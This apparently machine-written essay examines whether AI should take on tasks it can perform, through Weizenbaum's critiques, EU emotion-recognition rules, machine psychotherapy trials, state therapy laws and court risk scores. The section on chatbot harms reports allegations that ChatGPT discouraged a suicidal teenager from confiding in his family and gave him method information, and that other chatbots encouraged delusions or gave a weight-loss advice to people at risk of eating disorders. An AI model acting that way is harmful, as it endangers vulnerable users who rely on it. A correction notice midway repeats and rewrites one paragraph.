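# What AI can do and what it should be built to do: eight cases

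## Why being able to automate a task does not settle whether to do it

Automation is the transfer of a task from people to machines. For most of its history, it involved physical and routine work such as weaving, lifting, sorting and adding. Artificial intelligence has extended it to work that people used to think required judgment or conversation, and machines now drive cars, read medical scans and prove theorems. Philosophers and engineers have argued since at least the 1960s about whether a machine's ability to do a job is any reason to give it the job.

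Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who took part in that argument for decades, began working at General Electric in 1955 on ERMA, a system that processed checks for the Bank of America. According to David Berry's *The Limits of Computation*, Americans' use of checks had doubled from four billion a year in 1943 to eight billion in 1952, and bankers expected about a billion more every year. Few people have missed sorting checks by hand. In the 1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements back into questions, and the way people confided in it startled him. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and may even get some right, but "they ought not be given such tasks".

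### Can, may and ought

A system's capability is what it can do to a stated standard, whether or not anyone should use it for that. Whether someone may use it is a question of permission, and whether someone ought to use it is a question of duty or, more loosely, of what would be best. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation, a person may do something when she has no duty to refrain from it. A hospital can therefore be permitted to buy a diagnostic program without having a duty to buy one.

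Under Immanuel Kant's principle that "ought implies can", nobody has a duty to do the impossible. In symbols, the principle is O(A) → ◇A, where O(A) means that A is obligatory and ◇A means that A is possible. The converse, ◇A → O(A) or "can implies ought", is a separate claim, and it fails as a general rule. The hospital that can switch the diagnostic program on can also leave it off. If ability created duty, the hospital would have a duty to do both, which Kant's principle rules out because doing both is impossible.

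David Hume pointed out that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone, so getting from "a machine can do this" to "a machine should do this" requires a further premise, which people usually leave unspoken. The premise is roughly that the task is worth doing, all of its value lies in the result, the machine's result is at least as good as what people would otherwise produce, and handing the task over wrongs nobody and destroys nothing that outweighs the gain. All of this is true or nearly true of sorting checks, which is why nobody needed to state it, but people dispute nearly every part of it when the task is sentencing a defendant. Use that meets all these conditions is justified deployment, meaning that it is right all things considered, given the alternatives and the people affected.

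Building a system, deploying it (putting it to work on real cases) and using it on a particular occasion are different acts, often done by different people. A laboratory may be right to build something that an employer would be wrong to install. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, relied on such a distinction at his 1954 security hearing, when he was asked about his qualms over the hydrogen bomb. He set aside the question of use, but testified that once he saw how to develop the bomb he felt "one had to at least make the thing", because the 1951 design was "technically so sweet". Langdon Winner, who quotes the testimony in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), took it as evidence that technical accomplishment had become a temptation no one could reasonably be expected to resist. The testimony also shows how hard it is to keep development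 and use separate in practice, since by Oppenheimer's own account the only problem left afterwards was what to do about the bombs once one had them.

### The technological imperative

Critics call this pull from possibility to action the technological imperative. Its best-known wording is the title of Hasan Ozbekhan's 1967 paper for the System Development Corporation, *The triumph of technology: "can" implies "ought"*. The title reverses Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can", a reversal Ozbekhan saw as a problem. The abstract describes the title as "almost a riddle" and proposes, as a remedy, that planning establish norms first and then assess feasibility in light of them.

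In October 1965, the Canadian philosopher George Grant told an audience in Toronto, speaking of the space program, "If it can be done, it must be done". Grant was complaining that people had stopped asking whether technique served human good. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan used nearly the same words, and a post on the website McLuhan's New Sciences, *If it can be done, it must be done* (2019), leaves open which of them used the phrase first, or whether both borrowed it. Later writers often credit a similar rule to Dennis Gabor, the inventor of holography. But in a 1970 passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Dennis Gabor Quotes*, Gabor wrote that the most urgent problems of technology were no longer meeting primary needs but repairing the damage done by earlier technology.

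The slogan conflates several claims, which a teaching page from Aberystwyth University distinguishes: that what is technically possible ought to happen, that it must happen as an operational requirement, or that it inevitably will.

Few people argue outright that we should do everything we can do, but the physicist Edward Teller did. In a 1975 interview, he said that people should apply whatever they can understand and set themselves no limits. Lenk (1981) quotes the interview in *Herausforderung der Ethik durch technologische Macht* and rejects the idea. He considers it an especially delicate ethical question whether people should do everything they can, and thinks nobody can simply answer yes.

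Lenk thought the imperative was plainly false as a prediction that whatever can be made will be made, since only about 5% of patents reach production. I doubt that figure is enough on its own, because most inventors abandon patents for lack of a market, and someone who believes in inevitability could still claim that whatever is profitable will get made.

[Correction: the paragraph above contains a garbled sentence. It should read as follows.]

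Lenk thought the imperative was plainly false as a prediction, since only about 5% of patents reach production. But many patents fail for lack of a market, so a believer in inevitability could still claim that whatever is profitable will get made. Lenk's better counterexamples are the American government's decision to drop its supersonic airliner and the pause that molecular biologists imposed on some of their own genetic research in the 1970s, though he called both provisional. Winner was even less impressed by the moratorium, which was short-lived because the biologists soon decided that existing safeguards were adequate. The episode refutes strict inevitability, but it is weak evidence that restraint lasts.

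Winner's own version of the imperative is that a technology needs other things in order to work. Cars are useless without roads, fuel and repair shops, so a society that chooses cars must supply those too. This requirement is real, but it depends on an earlier choice. It also makes that choice hard to undo, which is a reason to ask, before other institutions have adapted to a system, whether to deploy it.

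A more troubling argument is that refusing to build a technology is futile, even if the technology may be harmful. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1947 that he and his colleagues did not even have the choice of suppressing their work, since suppression would only leave it to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. This is sometimes true, but someone has to show it case by case, and it applies far more to building a technology than to deploying it. If a court refuses to let a program sentence defendants, for example, they do not go to a less scrupulous court instead. The belief that refusal is futile can also be self-fulfilling, if every developer builds the technology because they expect the others to.

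### Reasons for keeping a task human

Some tasks are wrong whether a person or a computer does them. *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason* (Fuchs-Kittowski, 2023) records a minimal rule that Weizenbaum offered computer scientists at a 1979 conference near Vienna: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". For example, an objection to software that selects dissidents for arrest is an objection to the arrests. To check whether the task is the problem, one can ask whether the objection would remain if a competent person did the task instead.

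The harder cases are tasks that people rightly perform but that machines perhaps should not. John McCarthy, the AI pioneer at Stanford, reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly and could not see what was wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm it does to the patient and the surgeon.

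That reply points to three different reasons for keeping a task human. First, people may do the job better, especially if success is measured by more than the removal of a symptom. Second, the way someone does the task may matter. A patient may have a claim to be treated by somebody who sees a whole person, and a defendant may have a claim to a judge who can answer for the reasons behind a decision. Third, the work affects the person doing it. Weizenbaum thought that years of seeing patients as objects to cut and sew damaged surgeons, who came to see everyone that way, including themselves. More often, the argument is that people gain understanding, skill or satisfaction from doing something, which gives the activity value apart from what it produces.

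Some of these concerns are about performance and disappear once the machine is good enough, but principled objections remain even if the machine does the task better than any person. Surveys of the public find both kinds. Weizenbaum made clear that his objection was principled. He saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain, and he thought it wrong to argue from present ignorance that computers would never be able to do something.

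Imagining a perfect machine is a good way to separate whether AI can do a task from whether it should, though the method needs a standard for "perfect." A check has a correct account number, but people who disagree about the purpose of punishment will not agree on what a perfect criminal sentence would be.

Objections about performance should be judged against the human baseline, meaning how well the people who now do the task perform it, including their errors and biases. The choice of baseline is contentious. A developer may prefer to compare the system with the average practitioner and a critic with the best one, but for a patient who lives a day's travel from any clinic, the realistic alternative is no doctor at all.

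Human error is often a good reason to automate a task, but automation does not eliminate it, because people still choose the training data, set the thresholds and supervise the output. Bias in a hiring program is easier to test for than bias in a recruiter, since an auditor can submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the name and compare the answers. Yet a program that learned from a biased recruiter's choices may reproduce that bias and apply it to every applicant in the country, while the recruiter saw only a few. Evidence of human bias is therefore a reason to measure bias in both recruiters and programs.

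Institutions often try to combine automation with human judgment by keeping a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve the machine's decisions or can override them. The weakness of this arrangement is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Accuracy can make the bias worse, because a reviewer who found no errors in the last five hundred cases may be tempted to skim the next. And if the objection is to a machine making the decision at all, a person's approval answers it only if that person is really deciding.

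### Emotion recognition at work and in schools

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act illustrates both kinds of objection. It prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the compliance site Agent Liability EU, the ban covers systems that read facial expressions and vocal patterns. It applies to selling such a system, putting it into service and using it.

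The legislators gave their reasons in Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. They doubted the scientific basis of emotion recognition because people express emotion differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person does so at different times. They said the systems had limited reliability and generalizability and lacked specificity, and they feared discriminatory outcomes. They also called the systems intrusive and warned that the imbalance of power at work and in education could lead to unfavorable treatment.

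If the system were accurate for everyone, there would be no doubts about its scientific basis or reliability, and it would not discriminate by misreading some groups more often than others. But it would be more intrusive, because a camera that correctly detects an employee's resentment exposes more than one that is often wrong. The imbalance of power would also remain, because someone who needs the wages cannot easily refuse the camera.

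The law's structure suggests that these surviving grounds are a large part of the reason for the ban. Outside the banned settings, the Act generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk, which means it is lawful under conditions. The law firm Paul, Weiss gives 2 December 2027 as the deadline for meeting them. A shop that reads its customers' faces relies on the same doubtful science as an employer who reads the staff's, so inaccuracy alone cannot explain why legislators banned the employer's use and regulated the shop's. It also cannot explain the medical exception, since a wrong reading can do great harm in a clinic.

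The objection may not be to machines as such. Managers and teachers read faces all day, and nobody proposes to stop them. But an employer who paid someone to sit opposite each worker and write down every change of mood would face much the same protest. On that view, neither people nor machines should monitor emotions continuously, and machines matter because they make it cheap.

The European Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The German law firm Heuking (2026) says the basic structure of the prohibited practices category is unchanged, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS (2026) reports two new paragraphs of prohibitions in Article 5.

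### Speech recognition and eavesdropping

Weizenbaum's warning about speech recognition went further than the European ban, because he objected to building the technology at all. According to Downes's summary of a text he dates to 1970, Weizenbaum said scientists should refuse two kinds of work. The first was work that a civilized person ought to be disgusted even to contemplate, such as connecting an animal's visual system and brain to computers. The second was work with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, such as automatic speech recognition. He added that these judgments had moral force only for himself.

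In his 1976 book, Weizenbaum wrote that the Defense Department, the chief sponsor of speech recognition research, saw it as "a long step toward a fully automated battlefield", and he predicted that governments and other large organizations would use it for snooping. In his reply to McCarthy, he based this prediction on an August 1975 *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency was intercepting virtually all cable, telex and other non-telephone communications leaving the United States and sorting them by computer. He inferred that telephone calls escaped only because no machine could yet process speech. Although he rejected the idea that people ought to build whatever they can, his argument assumed that governments would use speech recognition once it worked.

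He was right about eavesdropping. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked, and that The Intercept reported on in 2015, described NSA programs for turning intercepted calls into searchable text. Military use has been far more limited than the automated battlefield he feared, though fighter pilots can give some cockpit commands by voice. His forecast also left out most of the technology's current uses, which include captioning speech for deaf viewers, taking dictation from people who cannot use a keyboard, and drafting doctors' notes.

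Those benefits expose a weakness in his test, because side effects that nobody can entirely foresee include good ones. A rule against irreversible inventions with such effects would have counted against the telephone too. Downes also finds this part of the argument weaker than Weizenbaum's general case for moral limits on science. The objection to eavesdropping still stands, and greater accuracy strengthens it, but it applies to one use of speech recognition rather than to building it. Strict limits on wiretapping would not have deprived deaf viewers of captions, as refusing to build the technology would have. Weizenbaum could have answered that limits on use depend on somebody being able to see the use, and the public learned about the NSA's transcription programs from a leak.

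## Psychotherapy by machine, from ELIZA to the state bans

Weizenbaum's objection to machine therapy grew out of his own program, ELIZA. It ran on a mainframe at MIT that many people could use at once from remote typewriters. A user typed a statement, and the program typed a reply. The conversation depended on the script, a file of words and rules that the program loaded at the start. The script that became famous, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, an American psychologist who encouraged patients to talk by reflecting their own statements back to them.

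### How ELIZA produced its replies

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained how the program worked, hoping that readers would then stop being impressed by it. It scanned each sentence from left to right for keywords, of which the largest script had about fifty. A script could rank its keywords, and the program gave priority to the highest-ranked one in the sentence. In Weizenbaum's example, "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. If "I" ranked higher, the program would print something dull, such as "You say you know everybody laughed at you". People who say "everybody" or "always" usually have a particular person or event in mind, so a script could rank "everybody" higher and have the program ask who in particular the user was thinking of.

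The program then compared the sentence with patterns attached to the keyword. The pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words, splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". Another rule drops the opening words and puts "hate" into a stock phrase to give "What makes you think I hate you". The rule doesn't depend on what the word means, so it works equally well for "admire". If a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed an empty remark or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

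That last device could look like insight. Early in the published sample conversation, the user typed that a boyfriend had insisted on the visit. Many lines later, when the talk had turned to the user's father, the user typed the single word "Bullies". ELIZA responded with a question about whether that had anything to do with the boyfriend. The program had only fallen back on something the user typed earlier, whereas a therapist who asked this would be drawing a connection between the two men.

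Weizenbaum chose a therapist because therapists are among the few people who can appear to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum noted that the patient supplies this assumption, just as users supply the knowledge and insight they attribute to the program. The assumption helps people feel heard, but he added that this feeling may be an illusion even with a human listener, which is hard to reconcile with some of what he wrote ten years later.

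### Users and psychiatrists respond

Even people who could have known how simple ELIZA was wanted to use it in private. EMHIC Global retells the best-known story, in which Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. Other users also wanted privacy, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*.

Professionals' interest in computer therapy bothered Weizenbaum more. In 1966, three psychiatrists wrote in *The Journal of Nervous and Mental Disease* that a suitable computer system could handle "several hundred patients an hour". They expected human therapists to help design and run the system, not to be replaced by it. 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect* recounts that the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a network of therapy terminals in cities. Supporters thought that a machine would be cheaper and that people might speak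 more freely to it.

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby took machine psychotherapy furthest. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, his own Doctor program was among the projects that moved into McCarthy's new AI laboratory at Stanford. McCarthy was therefore defending work done in his own laboratory when he later took up the subject. Colby later wrote PARRY, which imitated a person with paranoid schizophrenia, and then an interactive program called "Overcoming Depression".

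### Weizenbaum's argument

Weizenbaum meant his objection to hold however much the programs improved. In his April 1976 answer to McCarthy, he argued that a computer's experience of the world must differ from that of a person growing up, so its intelligence would remain alien to ours over a certain range of human affairs. He also claimed that anyone treated as less than a whole person is dehumanized.

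Weizenbaum knew that the second claim, taken strictly, would condemn much of medicine, since a surgeon could not operate without some psychological distance from the patient. He accepted that distance, provided that the surgeon still saw the patient, at some level, as a whole person. He would not accept a treatment that forced or even encouraged patients to see themselves as mere objects. He feared that therapy by computer necessarily does this, and he concluded that it could not "cure" anyone in a sufficiently broad sense of the word, even if it relieved their symptoms.

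The argument depends on the word "necessarily", and he gave little support for it. He came closest to describing a mechanism when he asked in his book what image a psychiatrist can have of a patient after coming to see therapy as the work of an information processor following rules. If treatment consists of applying rules to inputs, the patient is a source of inputs, and a patient treated that way may come to share that view. This could plausibly happen to some people, but he did not show that it must happen to everyone. Self-help books also give standard advice without persuading their readers that they are objects.

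He also believed that machine therapy would spread an image of what it means to be human, and he called the resulting harm to the whole culture prohibitive. In a passage of *Computer Power and Human Reason* quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he argued that computers amplify older pressures toward "an ever more mechanistic image" of man. He would therefore not have been content to let consenting adults decide for themselves, because the harm would also reach people who never used machine therapy.

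Some readers took Weizenbaum to be making a different argument. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976) reduced the book to two premises and a conclusion. The premises are that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because parts of human experience can't be put into words. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy. Buchanan objected that the first premise is hard to apply, since we sometimes want institutions to treat us as anonymous, as when we vote.

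Buchanan's version of the objection depends on computers being unable to do something, so a computer that could do it would refute the objection. A more capable computer is less likely to refute the argument about self-image, but that argument needs evidence about patients.

Joshua Lederberg (1976), a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, offered a third version in *Weizenbaum book*. He found most of the book's case against AI to be repeated assertions of personal faith, but he was persuaded by its argument that compassion and judgment depend on knowledge that comes only from a lifetime of being human or, as he put it, of "having shared love". He thought people should have to justify our trust in their moral leadership on the same grounds, a test that a bored therapist who has stopped caring also fails.

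### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy thought Weizenbaum was moralizing. In his review, he complained that Weizenbaum had condemned certain experiments and applications, including computer psychiatry, as "obscene" without showing that they were dangerous or would fail. He wanted people to judge such proposals by their benefits and drawbacks once they became concrete. They were not concrete in 1976, when no program could do psychiatry, and McCarthy invited readers to imagine the presidential candidates debating whether programs should do it.

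Weizenbaum's comparison with lobotomy rebuts the claim that a treatment that cures people needs no further defense, but it is a weaker objection to McCarthy's broader view. Lobotomy left many patients apathetic and dependent, and anyone weighing harms against benefits would count that against it. Under McCarthy's method, any comparable harm from machine therapy would count too, provided someone can detect it.

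Weizenbaum could have replied that this damage would be unusually difficult to detect, because patients who had learned to think of themselves as mechanisms might report that they felt fine. But an injury that never shows up in what people say, how they live or how they treat others is hard to tell from no injury.

Buchanan made a related complaint about Weizenbaum's question of why scientists who proposed a moratorium on some genetic experiments felt any need to give a reason. Buchanan answered that the public and its legislators cannot make informed decisions if scientists withhold their reasons. American legislators had to put their own reasons in writing when they took up machine therapy half a century later.

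The quarrel never really ended. Weizenbaum (1976) noted in September that Lederberg had revised his review, apparently in part because of Weizenbaum's comments, but that McCarthy did not seem inclined to change his. After *Physics Today* printed McCarthy's review in January 1977, *Book-review complaint* (Greenberger, 1977) protested that the magazine had let "the wolf tend the sheep" by choosing a reviewer whose own work the book attacked.

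### The Therabot trial

McCarthy's question is no longer hypothetical, because researchers have measured whether chatbots relieve symptoms. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025, *NEJM AI*) tested Therabot, a program that a Dartmouth College team built on large language models and trained with therapy dialogues written for the purpose.

The trial enrolled 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly gave 106 of them access to Therabot, with daily prompts for four weeks and optional use for four more. The other 104 went on a waiting list.

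After four weeks, depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points on a 27-point questionnaire in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. By eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Researchers often express such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups divided by the typical spread of scores, and by convention call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In this trial, *d* was 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for concerns about weight and eating. Participants used the program for more than six hours on average, and they rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients in other studies rated theirs with human therapists.

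Staff read Therabot's conversations with 106 people and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The models behind Therabot are now old, so these figures don't show how often a current model would make such mistakes. The trial also tested a chatbot with clinicians watching, while most people use chatbots without that supervision.

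The people who built the program also ran the trial, participants reported their own outcomes, and everyone knew which group they were in. Eight weeks is also short for conditions that often return.

### What a waiting list can show

The waiting-list group received no treatment and still improved by 4.2 points in eight weeks, more than half the improvement in the Therabot group. People tend to join trials when they feel worst, and many would have recovered somewhat anyway. Without a control group, all of the Therabot group's improvement would have been attributed to Therabot.

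A waiting-list control group accounts for recovery over time, but it cannot show what caused the remaining difference. Therabot users got a new and interesting program, daily reminders and the expectation of being helped, any of which might have lifted their mood. Waiting may also slow people's recovery, since someone promised treatment in two months has a reason to put off seeking it elsewhere. *Waiting List May Be a Nocebo Condition in Psychotherapy Trials* (Furukawa et al., 2014) compared trials of therapy for depression and found that patients on waiting lists did worse than patients who received no treatment. Comparison with a waiting list can therefore make any therapy, including therapy from people, look more effective than it is.

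An older study used a somewhat tougher comparison than a waiting list. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety Using a Fully Automated Conversational Agent* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) randomly assigned 70 students to two weeks with either Woebot, a scripted chatbot, or an electronic book about depression. Woebot's advantage on depression was an effect size of 0.44, about half of Therabot's against a waiting list, and it had no advantage on anxiety. The two studies also differed in program, participants and duration, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to the choice of control group. Darcy had founded the company that made Woebot.

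Neither trial compared a chatbot with a therapist, so neither shows whether the machine is as good as a person. To find out, researchers would have to assign patients at random to one or the other and follow them long enough to count relapses. To test Weizenbaum's claim, they would also have to ask how patients see themselves, which symptom questionnaires leave out. Patients in the Therabot trial answered questions about mood, worry, weight and their bond with the program, but a patient could improve on all of these measures while coming to think of himself as a faulty machine. Psychologists already have questionnaires on how far people see themselves as having feelings and a will of their own, and researchers could add one to a trial at little cost.

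The patients' ratings of the bond are some evidence against Weizenbaum's account, which implies that patients should feel processed. These patients mostly reported feeling understood. Weizenbaum would have recognized this reaction from his secretary, and would have replied that the patients were supplying the understanding themselves. That is a fair description of ELIZA, but less obviously of a modern language model, whose replies depend on what the patient's words mean. Even if he were right, mistakenly believing that one has been understood is a different harm from seeing oneself as an object, and telling patients plainly what they are talking to helps prevent that mistake.

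### The shortage of therapists

Comparing a treatment with a waiting list is a poor way to learn how the treatment works, but it may be the realistic comparison for a patient. More than 120 million Americans live in areas that the federal government classes as short of mental health professionals. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher on the Therabot trial, has said that for every available provider there are about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone. For patients who would otherwise get no treatment, a program that is safe and works better than nothing is worth having.

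Therapy with a human is not perfectly safe either. The psychologist Michael Lambert has estimated that 5 to 10% of adult patients finish therapy worse than they began it, and therapists often don't notice which ones.

Still, the shortage is an argument for machine therapy only where there is no therapist. It gives an insurer no grounds for sending patients to a program when a nearby therapist has an opening. Another option is to use software to get people to a human therapist sooner. *Closing the Accessibility Gap to Mental Health Treatment With a Personalized Self-Referral Chatbot* (Habicht et al., 2024, *Nature Medicine*) studied a chatbot from the British company Limbic that collects information from people referring themselves for therapy on the National Health Service. Across about 129,400 patients, referrals rose by 15% at services that used the chatbot and by 6% at similar services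 that did not, and the increase was larger among some minority groups. The study was not a randomized trial, several of its authors worked for Limbic, and more referrals do not create more therapists. But Weizenbaum's objection hardly applies, because no patient had to accept a machine as a therapist.

### Harms from chatbots

Most people who confide in a machine use a general chatbot, not a program that clinicians designed and supervise, and the worst reported cases involve general chatbots. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant, discouraged him from telling his family how he felt and gave him information about methods. OpenAI has denied that it caused his death. Megan Garcia had earlier made comparable claims in a suit against Character.AI, a service that offers conversations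 with invented characters, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer.

Individual cases cannot show how often chatbots make things worse, because lawsuits contain allegations and people already in danger may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. They also cannot show how often chatbots help, since a prevented suicide does not lead to a lawsuit. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which at 800 million users meant more than a million people a week.

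Experiments avoid some of these problems. In *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs From Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers*, Moore, Grabb, Agnew and colleagues (2025) gave language models and commercial therapy bots messages that a therapist should recognize as warning signs. Some of the systems treated a thinly disguised suicidal question as a request for facts about local geography, and some encouraged delusions. The models also expressed more stigma toward schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than toward depression. These are all failures of performance that better models can correct.

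The same paper argues that the working bond between patient and therapist requires a partner with an identity and something at stake, an objection that better models could not resolve. This is close to the core of Lederberg's argument and has the same weakness. The Therabot participants reported a bond with a partner that had nothing at stake, so anyone who thinks that bond was not real has to explain what it lacked and why that matters to a patient who is recovering.

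A chatbot built for a clinical purpose can still be unsafe. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, after users reported that it gave advice on counting calories and losing weight. Such advice would be ordinary in a magazine, but it can be dangerous for people at risk of an eating disorder.

### The Illinois act

Illinois responded by banning AI psychotherapy. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025, and it took effect immediately.

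The act's central clause forbids people and companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly includes therapy through internet-based AI. The act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioral health.

Another clause bars licensed therapists from letting an AI system make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. The ban on detection goes further than the European rules on emotion recognition, which exempt medical uses. AI may draft a treatment plan or recommendation only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

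Therapists may still use AI for office work and some support. It may schedule appointments, process bills and write routine messages about logistics. It may also keep records, including therapy notes, analyze anonymized data on clients' progress, and find outside resources or referrals. The therapist stays fully responsible for the output. If the software works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive a written explanation of its purpose and give specific consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

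The act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help or educational material that does not claim to be therapy. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces it and can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

The Illinois act fits the documented harms poorly. The maker of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, closed it to users in Illinois. ChatGPT stayed available because OpenAI does not offer it as therapy, so residents in distress could still use the kind of chatbot that the lawsuits are about. It is unclear whether the act covers a general chatbot that ends up improving or damaging someone's mental health. A legislature worried mainly about deaths might have regulated general chatbots first.

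### Counting the state laws

News reports often called Illinois the first state to ban AI therapy, but Nevada had acted two months earlier. Trackers also give different totals for the number of states with such laws, and the totals depend mainly on what one counts. By 1 January 2026, these laws were in force:

| State | In force | Main rule | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI; limits on selling users' data and on advertising | $2,500 per violation |
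| Nevada | July 2025 | No AI that is programmed to provide mental health care, or that its maker presents as able to | $15,000 per violation |
| Illinois | August 2025 | No therapy except by a licensed professional | $10,000 per violation |
| New York | November 2025 | AI companions must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users that they are not human | $15,000 per day |
| California | January 2026 | Similar duties for companion chatbots; no AI may imply that it holds a health care license | Varies; users can sue for $1,000 per violation |

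The number of state laws on therapy by machine depends on which kinds are counted. Two states, Nevada and Illinois, ban it. Utah also has a law written for mental health chatbots, which brings the count to three. Including any law that requires chatbots to respond to suicidal users adds New York and California, for a total of five, although both states let companies offer emotional support. Legislatures passed more laws during 2026, and any later total depends on the same choices. Trackers can also differ if some count bills that only one chamber has passed or laws that have not yet taken effect.

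McCarthy would have found Utah's approach the easiest to accept. Utah lets people use the product and tries to make sure they know what it is. It also gives companies a defense against some claims if they have documented how they test for safety and involved licensed professionals in development.

### Performance or principle

The Illinois legislature wrote in the act that it wanted qualified professionals to deliver therapy and wanted to protect consumers from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. State officials who promoted the law spoke of programs that draw on material from all over the internet and harm patients. On their face, these objections are about how well the programs perform. The act doesn't mention patients coming to see themselves as objects, and it applies the same prohibition to unlicensed people as to machines.

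But the rules do not follow from those reasons. If the worry is that programs are unqualified, a program that outperformed licensed therapists in large trials ought to have some way to qualify. The Illinois act provides none, so even a perfect program would be illegal there, just as ELIZA would be. The legislature can amend the law, but the people who would benefit have to persuade it to do so.

A flat ban has a practical defense. Software changes every few weeks, and a state licensing department cannot run a clinical trial on every update. A therapist who harms a patient can also lose a license and a livelihood, which a program does not have. But the company behind the program can lose its business, and states already hold companies responsible for products they cannot inspect one by one. They could require trials before sale, monitoring afterwards and a named clinician who is responsible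 for the system. The Illinois ban is reasonable as a temporary measure until such a scheme exists, but the act gives no reason that would justify a permanent ban.

The exemptions suggest such a reason. A priest or a peer supporter may counsel someone in despair without a license, so the restriction cannot be only about qualifications. The act describes peer support as coming from people with lived experience of mental health conditions. No improvement in a language model would give it that experience, which is Lederberg's point. Someone who has been through a psychotic episode can tell a frightened patient that it ends, and the reassurance helps partly because the speaker has lived through one.

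That is a good reason to keep human support available and pay for it, but a weaker reason to forbid the machine, because a patient who values shared experience can ask for a person and another may prefer a listener with no experiences. People sometimes tell a program things they are too ashamed to tell anyone else. Weizenbaum's argument about self-image might justify going further, but only if someone shows that the damage occurs, and it is still a conjecture after fifty years.

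His worry becomes more pressing if patients lose the choice. A health plan that pays for unlimited chatbot sessions but only four hours a year with a therapist would in effect choose the chatbot for most of its members, without any legislature acting. Some of them would probably conclude that their troubles did not merit a person's time. A state could prevent that by requiring insurers to keep offering human therapy on the same terms as before, and everyone still on a waiting list could use the chatbot.

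## Deciding bail, sentences and lawsuits

A defendant can't leave court the way a patient can close a therapy program they dislike. Weizenbaum put judging beside psychiatry among the tasks that computers should not be given. *The Limits of Computation* quotes him as writing that even when a computer's verdict was right, it would rest on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". He had suggested one reason in 1972, when he wrote that if no person is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has a basis for challenging it.

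The law professor Anthony D'Amato did not share Weizenbaum's alarm. In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (1977), he imagined a computer programmed with all the relevant constitutions, statutes and judicial decisions, and he offered Weizenbaum's own DOCTOR script as an example of what computers could already do.

American courts went on to adopt much simpler programs. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, often by setting bail, a sum the defendant must deposit to go free. Many judges first see a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Similar scores inform sentencing and parole. In their research review *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that most of these tools use old statistical methods instead of machine learning. One of the most prominent, the Public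 Safety Assessment, adds up points for nine factors such as age and past convictions.

### How consistently people judge

The case for machines starts with how inconsistent human judges are. *Refugee Roulette* (2007) reported that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants while a colleague in the same court granted it to 88%. Courts assign such cases more or less at random, so differences between the applicants can't explain a gap that wide. Judges also respond to irrelevant numbers. Birte Englich and colleagues had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a nine gave an average sentence of about eight months, compared with about five for those who rolled a three.

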